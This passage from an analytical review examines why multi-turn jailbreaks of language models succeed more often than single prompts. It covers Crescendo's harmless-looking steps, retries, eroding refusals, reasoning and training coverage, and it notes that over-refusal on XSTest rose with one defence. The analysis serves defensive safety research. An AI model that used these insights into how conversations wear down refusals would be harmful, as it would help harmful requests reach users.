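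Extra attempts inflate many published multi-turn rates but don't explain everything, because conversation still helped in the studies that matched the number of tries.

Crescendo fits the idea that a harmful request can be split into acceptable steps, since its messages looked ordinary when checked with GradSafe. Models also learn to be helpful, and a harmless question gives them no reason to refuse. But spreading the request over several turns does not seem essential, because human jailbreaks condensed into a single prompt worked about as often as the original conversations.

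The view that refusal wears down over a long conversation has the least support, since automated attacks often still worked or even improved when the history was cut. Similarly, when Guo and colleagues let their trained attacker continue for eight turns, the harmfulness of its attacks peaked at the third turn and then declined. They attributed the decline to the attacker's inability to plan that far ahead.

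*MultiBreak* found that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks grew with the number of turns, which seems to suggest the opposite. However, it groups its harmful goals by how many turns an attack needed to succeed. Goals that take six turns are probably harder to begin with, so single prompts would do worse on them even if conversation length had no effect on the model.

Reasoning has better support. In Cisco's test, turning reasoning on halved one Grok model's multi-turn ASR. Ma and colleagues measured the effect of brief deliberation more cleanly, because they also tested their assess-then-decide instructions on models they had not trained. On Qwen3 8B, the instructions alone lowered multi-turn ASR from 53.9% to about 28%, but needless refusals on XSTest rose from 7.2% to between 10% and 15%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the instructions lowered multi-turn ASR by six points or less.

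Ma and colleagues explain the benefit by citing earlier research which found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. A model that has learned to open with a refusal is vulnerable once the conversation makes a cooperative opening seem natural, and writing out a decision first makes that opening less likely. If so, reasoning complements the coverage explanation, because working out what the user wants lets a model apply what it knows about harm to inputs unlike any in its safety training.

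The evidence favours explaining the gap by limited training coverage combined with an attacker who learns from the model's replies. Retries and harmless-looking steps widen the gap for particular attacks, and reasoning makes it much smaller on some models. This is weaker than the popular claim that training on fixed sets of prompts explains the gap, because training also covers many single prompts poorly and, with the right method, single-prompt training can protect conversations.

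### What developers don't disclose

The premise that frontier developers train mostly on single messages is the hardest to check, because they don't publish their refusal-training data. Guo and colleagues write that current methods focus mainly on single-round scenarios. That fairly describes the published research in 2025, but it isn't evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

OpenAI says new training made GPT-6 Astra more robust over longer trajectories as well. That leaves open how much of the data consisted of conversations, and whether the attacker models that helped produce it adapted as Astra improved, as they did in MTSA. If they didn't, the training set was still fixed, only larger and more varied.

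The evidence for older models is only indirect. Multi-turn ASR fell steeply from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in Zhang and colleagues' test, whereas most of the standard single-prompt methods in Li, Li and colleagues' experiments did not lower it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.6 27B. GPT-5's improvement therefore probably came from something other than more single-prompt refusals, such as reasoning, training on conversations, or safeguards around the model. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, single-turn resistance improved and multi-turn resistance may not have. That looks more like the result of single-prompt training, but a change in reasoning or in Cisco's choice of prompts could produce the same pattern.

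A developer could settle the question by training one model twice, with and without multi-turn conversations in the safety data, and running the same single-turn and multi-turn tests on both versions. The closest public equivalent is Guo and colleagues' before-and-after comparison, which used models with seven billion parameters.
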